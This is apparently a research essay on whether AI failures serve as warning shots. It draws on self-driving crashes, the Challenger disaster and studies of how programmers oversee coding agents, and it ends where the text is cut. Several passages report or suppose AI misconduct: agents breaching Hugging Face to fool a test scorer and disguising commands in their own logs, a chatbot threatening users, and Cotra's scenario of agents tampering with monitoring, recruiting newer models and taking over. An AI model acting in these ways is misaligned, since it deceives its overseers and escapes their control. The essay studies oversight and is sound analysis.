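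In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash. Its work on plane crashes is one reason flying has become so safe, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*. The board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The operator, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown operators failing to watch the road.

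Uber had warnings before the crash that killed Herzberg. The board counted 37 crashes and other incidents in the previous 18 months that involved Uber's test cars in self-driving mode. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car, so a company could have studied nearly all of these minor crashes without finding the cause of the fatal one, which illustrates Manuele's objection to Heinrich. A manager named Robbie Miller gave a more useful warning. Days before Herzberg's death, he emailed Uber executives to say that the cars were routinely getting into accidents that damaged them, as the news site The Information later reported.

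Uber stopped testing on public roads after the death. When it resumed that December, it put two people in each car and no longer disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking. It sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Uber did not learn enough from its near misses to prevent a death. But the death made it change while it still had only a test fleet, so the case counts as a success if the disaster to avoid was a careless company putting thousands of unsafe cars on the road.

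Regulators forced the correction at Cruise. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. *How safe are self-driving cars?* (2023) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced an investigation of Cruise's fleet of nearly 600 cars on October 17, and that California suspended the company's driverless service a week later. State officials said that Cruise had not at first shown them the footage of the dragging.

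*Cruise's driverless car accident underlines the risks of AI* (2023) reports that Cruise halted all its operations and promised to overhaul its safety procedures only after California had barred it. General Motors, its owner, had set Cruise a target of $1 billion in revenue by 2025, so it had a strong motive to keep the cars on the road as well as a motive to make them safe. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The case supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who give some of the credit to regulators' power to revoke licences, more than it supports Hanson, who pictures owners testing and correcting on their own initiative.

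Waymo is an example of a company that survived its mistakes and corrected them. Semafor reported that Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in May 2025 after several had run into gates and chains. A recall of this kind usually means a software update, which can fix the same fault in every car at once, whereas repairing the roof of one mine doesn't make any other mine safer.

But an update can also leave the fault in place. Waymo's cars had been driving past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing in Atlanta, Austin and other places. Waymo said it had installed a fix across its fleet by November 17, 2025, and it issued a formal recall that December. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these were near misses, or at least precursors, and the company acted on them.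 In November 2026, however, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Waymo's first response did not count as a full fix in the formula, so it would have been wrong to set r to 1 just because a recall followed. But the regulator checked whether the change had held, which is the last of the six steps that Gnoni and Saleh describe. The cars kept carrying passengers for the year in between.

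When a power cut knocked out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco shortly before Christmas 2025, Waymo's cars treated the dead signals as four-way stops and sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and cars stood blocking intersections, according to Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*. The cars waited for human approval and nobody was hurt, so in one sense the safeguard worked. But a team large enough for an ordinary evening could not oversee the fleet when many cars needed help at once.

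By late 2026, regulators were tightening some rules and relaxing others. In November, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over people directing traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The federal government was also drafting rules on how driverless cars must behave, which Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) describes as a response to mishaps.

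Yet the same government was making it easier to put driverless cars on the road. It gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for a driverless car, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). It also proposed letting driverless cars omit the brake pedal, according to Hawkins's *After 3,900 Waymo Recalls, The US Suggests Removing Brake Requirements For Robotaxis* (2026). This isn't necessarily careless, since a pedal is little use in a car with no driver. But if a company loses confidence in its software, it can't easily put a human driver in a car without a brake pedal.

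Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against assuming that every use of AI will go the way of cars. When a car hits someone, people can fairly easily establish which company's product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. With social media, researchers still disagree about how much harm the algorithms that choose which posts people see have done, and regulators have been slow to act. Some failures by AI agents are easy to trace, like car crashes. Grigorev knew within hours that his database was gone and which agent had deleted it. But if an agent that screens job applications turned away slightly too many good candidates at a thousand companies, none of the candidates would know, and the companies might never have a reason to check.

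## The case that warnings will be ignored, misread or hidden

People who expect warnings but doubt that anyone will heed them have four arguments, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### When a failed attempt looks funny

In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users. People shared the threats as jokes and set them to music. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that most early warnings will look like this. When a system is too weak to do what it threatens, the attempt seems amateurish or even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill you. Adults can laugh at the child because almost all children grow up to be safe, but nobody has similar grounds to expect the same of Sydney's successors.

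Gwern argues more broadly that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from an event. Two people can agree on the facts of a near miss, yet one concludes that disaster was close and the other that the danger is overblown because nothing happened. During the Cold War, commanders came close to ordering a nuclear attack several times. Some people cite this as evidence that the world was lucky, and others as evidence that the safeguards held. Someone who won't worry about AI until there is a warning shot may just be waiting for whatever event convinces them.

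Microsoft treated Sydney's threats as a bug it could easily patch. Gwern thinks the patches fixed nothing fundamental, because Sydney-like characters later turned up in other companies' models. But those models had probably learned from the many Sydney transcripts online, so a sceptic could reasonably call the resemblance imitation.

The argument is weaker for failures that do some damage. If an agent tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money and then spent it, people at the company would take it seriously. Gwern excludes such cases by defining a warning shot as an event in which nothing bad happened. The argument therefore matters most if AI systems go from laughable to unstoppable with little in between.

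### One event, several explanations

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that people will recognise an event as a warning only if they already have a view of AI that explains it. They criticise allies who wait for a small disaster to persuade others.

Suppose an AI system that runs life-support machines kills patients to reduce costs and suffering. Reports of the deaths would probably arrive one hospital at a time. One hospital would blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and a victim's family might suspect murder. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have settled on another explanation or lost interest.

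In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and people interpreted the incident very differently. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and did not know how to prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treated it mainly as a warning to people who defend computer networks. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes replies from social media users who called it a marketing stunt or said the agents were only copying hacker stories from their training data. Its columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, answered that a company under attack has little reason to care where the attacker got the idea. People who argue with journalists online are not a representative sample, but anyone who believed these explanations could ignore the breach.

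More damage may not settle such disagreements. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people who disagreed about AI risk what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 0.1%. They expected to raise it to only 0.25% after a series of incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, and to 1% if evaluators found a system that could copy itself and avoid being shut down. However, a government doesn't have to think human extinction is likely to regulate a technology that has killed 100,000 people.

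Engineers can also learn from an accident, as they do from plane crashes, without any change in public opinion.

### What a warning needs in order to work

Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligent AI have proposed eight conditions for a successful warning shot. One case they consider is an AI-assisted cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid or fuel pipeline.

| Condition | What it means | Would the cyberattack meet it? |
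|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible | Yes. Hackers have done this without AI, and agents have since carried out most of the work in attacks on other targets |
| Timely | People can still prevent something worse | Probably, since such attacks are already possible |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Yes, if it disrupts daily life |
| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to feel like a single moment | Doubtful, if attacks get worse little by little |
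| Unexpected | It surprises people who saw no danger | Doubtful, because experts have predicted it for years |
| Attribution | People believe that AI caused it | Fairly likely |
| Backlash | People want to restrain AI development | Unlikely |
| Available response | Somebody has a workable policy ready | Depends on what people prepare beforehand |

Two older attacks show why disruption to daily life matters. In 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians, but it came back within hours and few people outside the security industry remember it. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol.

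Backlash is the hardest condition to meet, because an attack that uses AI is also a reason to buy AI for defence. According to Platformer, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones. Within days, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to share open AI tools for security. The alliance may well help the next victim, but it does not help anyone stop an agent inside the company that built it.

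The list sets a high bar, because a warning counts as successful only if it leads to restraints on AI development that help prevent extinction. A warning that led only to a rule requiring pipeline operators to keep a manual override would not count, although the rule would be a corrective response. Some of the conditions also seem unnecessary. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* observes that little about the Hugging Face breach was new, yet AI policy seemed to shift afterwards.

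### How NASA got used to damaged seals

People can get used to a fault even when they understand it well. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, an idea she developed from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections. Each joint had a second ring as a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor the manufacturer, Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the rings. But in a 1977 test, pressure opened a joint that it was supposed to close. A NASA engineer called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged, but Thiokol did not think the opening would cause significant problems.

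Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981, on the shuttle's second mission. Managers did not mention the damage at the top-level review before the next flight. A year later, they accepted that the second ring might not work as a backup, and then waived the rule that required one. When the damage returned in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode no more than 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5%.

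In April 1985, gas eroded 0.171 inches of a sealing ring in a space shuttle booster's nozzle joint, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The ring had never sealed, and the gas had begun to erode the backup ring. The project manager imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's final flight.

One of NASA's safety checks was making the damage more common. Technicians tested the joints for leaks by pumping in air, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. One of the first nine flights had damage in the joints between booster sections. After NASA raised the test pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the flights had damage or leakage there. NASA and Thiokol knew that higher pressure made more holes, but they wanted to be sure the test would detect a bad seal.

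Cold weather made the rings slower to seal. All four flights with joints at 63°F or below had heat damage to the rings, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The night before the launch, managers looked only at the flights with damage, which hid the link between cold and damage. Challenger's joint was at about 31°F. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, said it was "a kind of Russian roulette" to keep relying on past luck.

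In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why this seemed reasonable to the people involved. A clean flight often followed one with a damaged ring, so engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Nobody expected the most unusual damage to recur, and common damage came to look normal. NASA also had to keep to a schedule to get its funding from Congress, and senior officials relied on the project teams' own assessments of risk. In February 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the rings had been reduced to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review.

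Accounts differ on how much people knew. The Presidential Commission concluded that those who approved the launch did not know the rings' recent history, and would very probably have refused if they had known all the facts. If so, the accident was partly a failure of reporting, which better reporting could fix. But Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and that what mattered was how they defined the risk. "Everyone" is probably too strong, since the former head of NASA told the commission he had had no specific concerns about the joint. Still, the engineers and managers closest to the rings knew a great deal and kept approving flights.

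Even after the deaths, NASA only partly corrected course. It moved managers out, tracked faults more carefully and gave astronauts a say in launches, but its new safety office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended. Later budget cuts reduced the safety staff again. In 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up because of damage from a piece of foam, another fault that NASA had come to accept.

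NASA heeded some warnings about the shuttle. Vaughan notes that it always stopped flying to fix faults that clearly threatened to destroy a shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, and that the accidents it avoided after Challenger are easy to overlook. The dangerous faults were the ambiguous ones that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. A coding agent that issues one bad command and then works well for a month gives its users similarly mixed evidence.

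### Failures that nobody sees

More capable AI systems may hide their failures. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, argued in August 2026 that it might be the last clear warning people get.

Cotra's argument starts from the agents' aim, which was to fool a test's automated scorer. Platformer explains that they had already found a way to work out the answers and wanted to keep the scorer from detecting this, although people first thought they had broken in to steal the answers. Some agents disguised commands in the records of their own work. Cotra thinks they made little effort to deceive human investigators, and that later agents could deceive them much better if they tried.

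Cotra describes how this might lead to a takeover. Some agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, tamper with the systems meant to detect it, and recruit the company's newer, more capable models. As the company delegates more of its work to these models, the operation gains control over how the company builds AI, while governments and armies come to depend on that AI. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step in about six months, or early 2027. They may not take that step even if they can, and the later steps require people to miss a growing operation for a long time.

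Companies can hide failures too. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* calls it lucky that the breach became public, which it did partly because Hugging Face disclosed it and OpenAI probably felt it had to respond. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, no outside victim could have reported it.

On the other side, *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that developers replace their models so often that a model may not have time to wait until it is strong enough to take over. If it expects retraining to change its goals before then, it might make a clumsy early attempt that people can see.

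Hiding failures also has to work almost every time. If each hidden failure has an independent 1% chance of being discovered, people have a 63% chance of discovering at least one out of 100, and a 95% chance of discovering at least one out of 300. But the chances may not be independent, because a single trick that defeats the company's monitoring could keep all 300 failures hidden.

Another reply is that people can test for the abilities that hiding requires. A tester could give an agent a chance to alter its own log while keeping a second log out of its reach. Cotra and Piper, in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, want less effort spent on proving that today's systems are safe and more on recognising dangerous ones in future. Tests like the one with two logs work best before a system is good at hiding, because a system that detected the test could leave its log unaltered.

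### Warnings that people acted on

People who expect warnings to be ignored often cite Covid. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022) says he had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as a practice run, but by late 2022 he saw almost no progress. If governments would not agree to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even after a pandemic had killed millions, he did not expect them to agree on AI. He thought only a few researchers supported the experiments, whereas AI has enormous commercial interests behind it.

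Readers replied that Covid was just one case. Governments and companies fixed the Y2K computer bug before it could do much harm. The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, and astronomers track asteroids although none has destroyed a city. Governments also responded forcefully to the attacks of September 11, 2001, though forceful responses are not always wise. One reader who had worked on pandemic policy in Britain found officials easy to influence. Soares's defenders answered that controlling AI is much harder than any of these tasks, so governments would have to do better than they ever have.

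The response to the Hugging Face breach offers evidence for both sides. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, visited Congress soon after the breach and told reporters that it had "not really" come up. Altman did say he was open to mandatory testing before release. By September, Mowshowitz's *AI #185* reported that people were openly discussing whether AI might kill everyone, and that two members of Congress had introduced a ban on superintelligence. But Mowshowitz gave much of the credit for the discussion to a researcher who had publicly resigned from Anthropic.

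ITPro reported that OpenAI also paused work on a different model, Astra, after the model passed a critical threshold for hacking ability. By September, Mowshowitz was recommending GPT-6 Astra to his readers. The pause was short, though it may have given OpenAI time to add safeguards.

### What would count against this position

Pessimists expect some alarm after an incident, so a bill or a brief pause is not strong evidence against them. Stronger evidence would be a company that tightened its oversight after a failure that hurt nobody, and kept the new rules for several years even as it lost customers because of them. NASA lost that kind of discipline between Challenger and Columbia. If well-known sceptics changed their minds and named an incident as the reason, that would count against the claim that warnings only persuade people who were already worried.

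The claim about hidden failures is harder to test, because a drop in reported incidents could mean either that people had fixed the causes or that the agents had learned to hide their failures. Outside testers could secretly plant failures in a company's systems and count how many its staff found. If the staff kept finding nearly all of them as the models improved, including failures that capable agents had tried to disguise, Cotra's fear would look much less likely to come true.

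## Whether people are giving up review of AI agents

If people give up checking AI systems through a series of sensible steps, the change should already be visible among programmers, who adopted agents early and whose tools can log each approval. On this view, programmers will review less and less as agents improve. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect people to find easier ways to stay in control.

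### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but on the company's API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products, they could see only separate tool calls, such as a single command or email. Privacy rules kept them from reading these records themselves, so they had Claude classify the calls.

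Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions ran about 20% of their sessions on full auto-approval, in which the agent never asks permission. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Anthropic did not release its automated reviewer until March 2026, so in most of these auto-approved sessions, probably nothing checked the agent's actions before they ran.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns (a turn lasts from a user's request until the agent stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when it goes wrong. Someone who approves each step has little reason to interrupt.

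That is probably true of many users, but many interruptions are not safety checks. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to give Claude missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Some people interrupted because they already had the help they needed.

The study also can't fully separate people who reduced their oversight over time from those who wanted little to begin with. The figures for auto-approval cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by early 2026 was running roughly five a day. These heavy users may have wanted auto-approval from the start. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise comes from people finding the setting. Less intervention can also be a reasonable response to a better agent. Among Anthropic's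 staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human in the loop, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications, they found that it sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when there was none, but was nearly always right when it classified them as having none. But a firm may review its agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample had almost a million calls, so 0.8% is about 8,000 apparently irreversible actions, though some may have been simulations.

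People were less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step is impractical when there are thousands. As agents take on harder tasks, the overall share of calls involving people could fall even if nobody's habits change.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check on some of this. A Stanford team collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. Within eight months, the share of sessions in which an agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Yet the programmers still interrupted 4.5% of turns in Claude Code sessions, a rate that stayed stable over time. They corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after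 about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code.

But this pushback comes after the agent has finished its turn, which is soon enough to fix bad code but too late to stop the agent from deleting a database table. Programmers also miss some security weaknesses. The code they accepted into their projects introduced 0.47 weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote nearly everything, compared with 0.12 when people wrote the code themselves.

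Baumann and colleagues disagree with Anthropic about how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it. In the Stanford data, it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than people interrupted it. Which finding holds more widely matters because people could safely watch agents less closely if agents reliably stopped when they were unsure. The Stanford sample may not be typical, since it consists of early adopters who chose to make their work public.

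### What people approve

When Anthropic announced in August 2026 that automated review would become the default, it said users were accepting 97% of approval prompts, up from the 93% it had reported in March. The rejection rate had more than halved, from 7% to 3%. People may have been paying less attention, or agents may have been making more sensible requests. The people answering the prompts may also have changed, because users who had turned the prompts off were no longer counted.

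Users with the same high acceptance rate can differ greatly in how carefully they review an agent's requests. Suppose two users each review 1,000 requests, five of them dangerous, and accept 97%. The careful user rejects all five dangerous requests and 25 that are merely unhelpful. The careless user rejects 30 requests for using the wrong tool and accepts all five dangerous ones.

People were much choosier about plans, accepting only 61% of those Claude presented for approval. Users usually see a plan before the work starts, when they have opinions about what should happen. A related Anthropic study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but a good plan can still lead to a disastrous command. A plan to remove duplicate systems would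 have sounded reasonable to Grigorev, but his agent could not tell the duplicates from the real system.

The settings are stronger evidence that people are giving up review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed, so the agent could do almost anything without asking. Sixty-two percent of users had used this bypass or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run unprompted, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

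Some of the bypassed sessions may have been harmless. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the tool's documentation, recommends the bypass only inside isolated environments, where an agent can't reach anything important. The August figures don't separate people who followed this advice from people who turned off the prompts on a laptop with access to a live database.

### A dangerous command among the harmless ones

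Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

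The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. The results overlapped as follows:

| | Automated reviewer stopped it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester stopped it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester allowed it** | 800 | 110 |

Adding an inattentive person to a good automated reviewer achieves very little. The automated reviewer alone missed 116 commands, and 110 of those would still have got through if a tester had also checked everything it allowed.

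The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Part of the testers' decline may be because people who click through quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the group that reaches 50.

The test probably understates how well people review agents at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if an agent wiped a database. They also knew less about the code than programmers know about their own projects. A shop's developer might stop at a command because it named the database of customers' orders, while a hired tester would see only another unfamiliar name.

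The commands may also have been unusually easy for the automated reviewer. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the reviewer missed about nine of them (17%). In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which reports an outside test, found that harm still occurred in about 15% to 21% of risky tasks with six existing safeguards, including Anthropic's reviewer running on another company's model.

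Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. These users were doing their own work, so one objection to the experiment doesn't apply here. But they chose how to supervise the agent, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so the manual sessions may have had more opportunities for serious damage.

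### Why people stop noticing

Researchers who study pilots knew about automation complacency long before AI agents. People check a system less when it usually works. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which the automation missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt. Professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time, even when the information they needed to catch the fault was available.

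Even diligent people can become complacent about reviewing an agent's commands. Someone who has approved 200 harmless commands has correctly learned that the next one will almost certainly be harmless. Reading it properly takes as long as it did the first time and almost never reveals a problem. The prompt also interrupts whatever the person is thinking about, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way to get back to it.

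Dangerous commands may be harder to catch because they are rare. Psychologists have found that in visual search tasks, people miss a target more often when it seldom appears, even when finding it is their job. This is a problem for airport staff who look for weapons in luggage X-rays. If approval prompts work the same way, people will catch a smaller share of an agent's dangerous commands as the agent improves, and checking will stop being worthwhile sooner than it would with a fixed catch rate. In the invoice example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below about 1.5% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of errors, compared with 0.25% if the reviewer catches 80%.

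Even people who are paying attention may not provide an independent check. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomised trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* in which 50 analysts used a coding agent to evaluate a policy and recommend whether to keep it. For four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

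Neither option was wrong, so agreeing with the agent wasn't a mistake. But most of these experts' choices followed a coin flip, and they generally did not seem to realise how much the agent had influenced them. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. This makes it harder to interpret the finding that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, because a user could send back a plan several times over details and still adopt the agent's view of the main question.

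### How automated review became the default

At the start of 2026, Claude Code was read-only by default and needed the user's explicit approval to edit files or run commands, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of agent products and their safety features. In March, Anthropic offered automated review as an option, called auto mode.

Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported that auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14. Some users who had chosen another default saw a one-time prompt with the option to switch. Anthropic also stopped charging users on these plans for the reviewer's extra computation, which removed a small reason to avoid auto mode.

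Auto mode then became the default for more users. Aleinikov (2026) noted in *Claude Code Modes Compared* on September 28 that Claude Code started in auto mode from version 2.1.283. According to Anthropic's documentation, that version dropped the restriction to certain plans for people working in a terminal or the code editor VS Code. On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most of its Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It also said that administrators at larger companies would get an email before auto mode became their default too.

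The change was still in force in November. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on November 12, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Automated scripts, agents that developers build with Anthropic's toolkit, and a configuration for American health-privacy law still start in manual mode.

People keep some control in auto mode. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Companies can turn auto mode off. The tool also won't automatically approve a command it recognises as deleting a critical folder. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, but this relies on them to notice when the stakes have risen. Grigorev didn't notice, though the engineer at Gusto does and returns to manual approval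 for live infrastructure.

Auto mode's effect on oversight depends on how each person handled prompts before. It adds a check for people who bypassed every prompt. It also sets aside the broadest rules people had written to avoid prompts, so commands that used to run unchecked now go to the reviewer. For people who read every prompt carefully, it replaces their judgement with a model's, which Anthropic conceded in March was "arguably a regression". The new default applies to anyone who has never chosen a setting, whether or not they were reading the prompts.

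### Outside programming

Most of this evidence comes from programming, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, compare it with the previous version and restore that version if needed. A lawyer might need almost as long to check a contract drafted by an agent as to write it. Lawyers may therefore be slower to trust agents, as Anthropic suggests, but they may also find it harder to supervise the agents they do use.

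In a wider study, Anthropic (2026) let a Stanford laboratory analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude from April and May through a tool that hid the conversations themselves. In nearly three quarters of them, the person led and Claude helped, and people usually reworked what it produced. But in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude a consequential task, one that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such tasks for themselves.

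Organisations may be loosening their rules much faster than this. In a survey by the software company JumpCloud, the share of organisations that required a person to review high-risk AI actions beforehand fell from 40% to 25% in six months. The share that let agents take such actions with no human involved rose from 11% to 26%. These figures come from a post on the company's blog, *The Dangerous Drop in Human Oversight of Autonomous AI* (Krishna, 2026).

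JumpCloud sells tools for controlling access to computer systems, so it has an interest in alarming its customers. Krishna doesn't say how many organisations were surveyed, exactly what "high-risk" means or whether the same organisations answered both times. Such a large change in six months could easily come from asking different people. If the figures are right, companies are giving up advance review as a matter of policy, which would be more serious than individual programmers getting tired of prompts. An independent survey that followed the same organisations over time would be much stronger evidence.

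### Less oversight, or a better reviewer

People might be abandoning oversight of agents, or they might be passing a tedious part of it to a reviewer that does it better. The bypassed prompts look like abandonment, except where the agent was working in an isolated environment. Auto mode looks more like a transfer to a better reviewer. Even if people normally stop four times as many dangerous commands as they did in Anthropic's experiment, they would stop only about 54%, far fewer than the automated reviewer. That is a good reason for someone worried about a deleted database to prefer the automated reviewer.

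Nearly all the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which sells the product and benefits when people let its agents run for longer. It promotes auto mode partly by saying that customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes. The results may still be accurate, and Anthropic also published its reviewer's 17% miss rate. But an outside group should repeat the experiment before anyone treats 13.6% as a general fact about human review.

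A better reviewer may not lead to fewer accidents either. In the experiment, the testers let 910 dangerous commands through, nearly eight times as many as the 116 the automated reviewer let through. But if people responded to automated review by giving agents so much more work that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as before.

Automated reviewers also tend to share blind spots. Suppose a faulty update makes 50 users' agents attempt the same bad command. If each user has an independent 13.6% chance of stopping it, there is a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.864⁵⁰) that at least one will stop it and can warn the others. If an automated reviewer checks the command instead and always allows it, nobody will stop it. This matters most for damage that people can't easily see, such as a leaked password, since they would soon notice a deleted database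 anyway.

People can still interrupt the agent, overrule the reviewer and turn auto mode off, so Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably count automated review as one of the options they expected engineers to find. But automated review also looks like one of the small, sensible decisions that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. People approved so many prompts without reading them that a company could make a good case for no longer asking. If people later become equally careless about reviewing plans or finished work, a company could make the same argument for handing over those decisions too.

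On current evidence, programmers are giving up approving each action an agent takes, but many still watch, correct and reject its work. It is much less clear whether this leaves them with enough control.

### Data that would help decide

Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. A company that makes coding agents could run a similar test by occasionally showing a fake dangerous command to programmers who had agreed to take part, while they worked on their own projects, and recording how many they stopped. If they stopped 80% of the commands, the case for automated review would be much weaker, while a rate of 20% would mean that approval prompts were probably never much of a safeguard.

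It would also help to know how auto mode's users supervised their agents before. The new default has increased oversight if most of them bypassed the prompts, but may have reduced it if most read the prompts. Anthropic could publish how the share of sessions started with prompts bypassed has changed since August. If people use auto mode as a safer alternative to the bypass, that share should have fallen.

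Counts of serious accidents, preferably from insurers or outside auditors, would be even more informative. They would need to cover accidents per user as well as per action, because an agent that causes half as many accidents per action but takes ten times as many actions will cause five times as many accidents.

Researchers could also test whether people can go back to reviewing an agent's actions themselves. They could ask programmers who had relied on auto mode for a year to approve every action themselves for a day, with a few fake dangerous commands among the real ones. If these programmers caught far fewer of the fake commands than people who had kept reviewing by hand, they would be losing the ability to oversee their agents, even if accidents had become rarer.

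## Whether people and organisations grow more careful after a near miss

Researchers have found that a near miss often makes people less careful. They have studied close calls with hurricanes, spacecraft, airliners and faulty control-room software, but rarely with AI agents. If programmers are no longer approving their agents' actions, a close call might still persuade some of them to start again.

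### When luck looks like success

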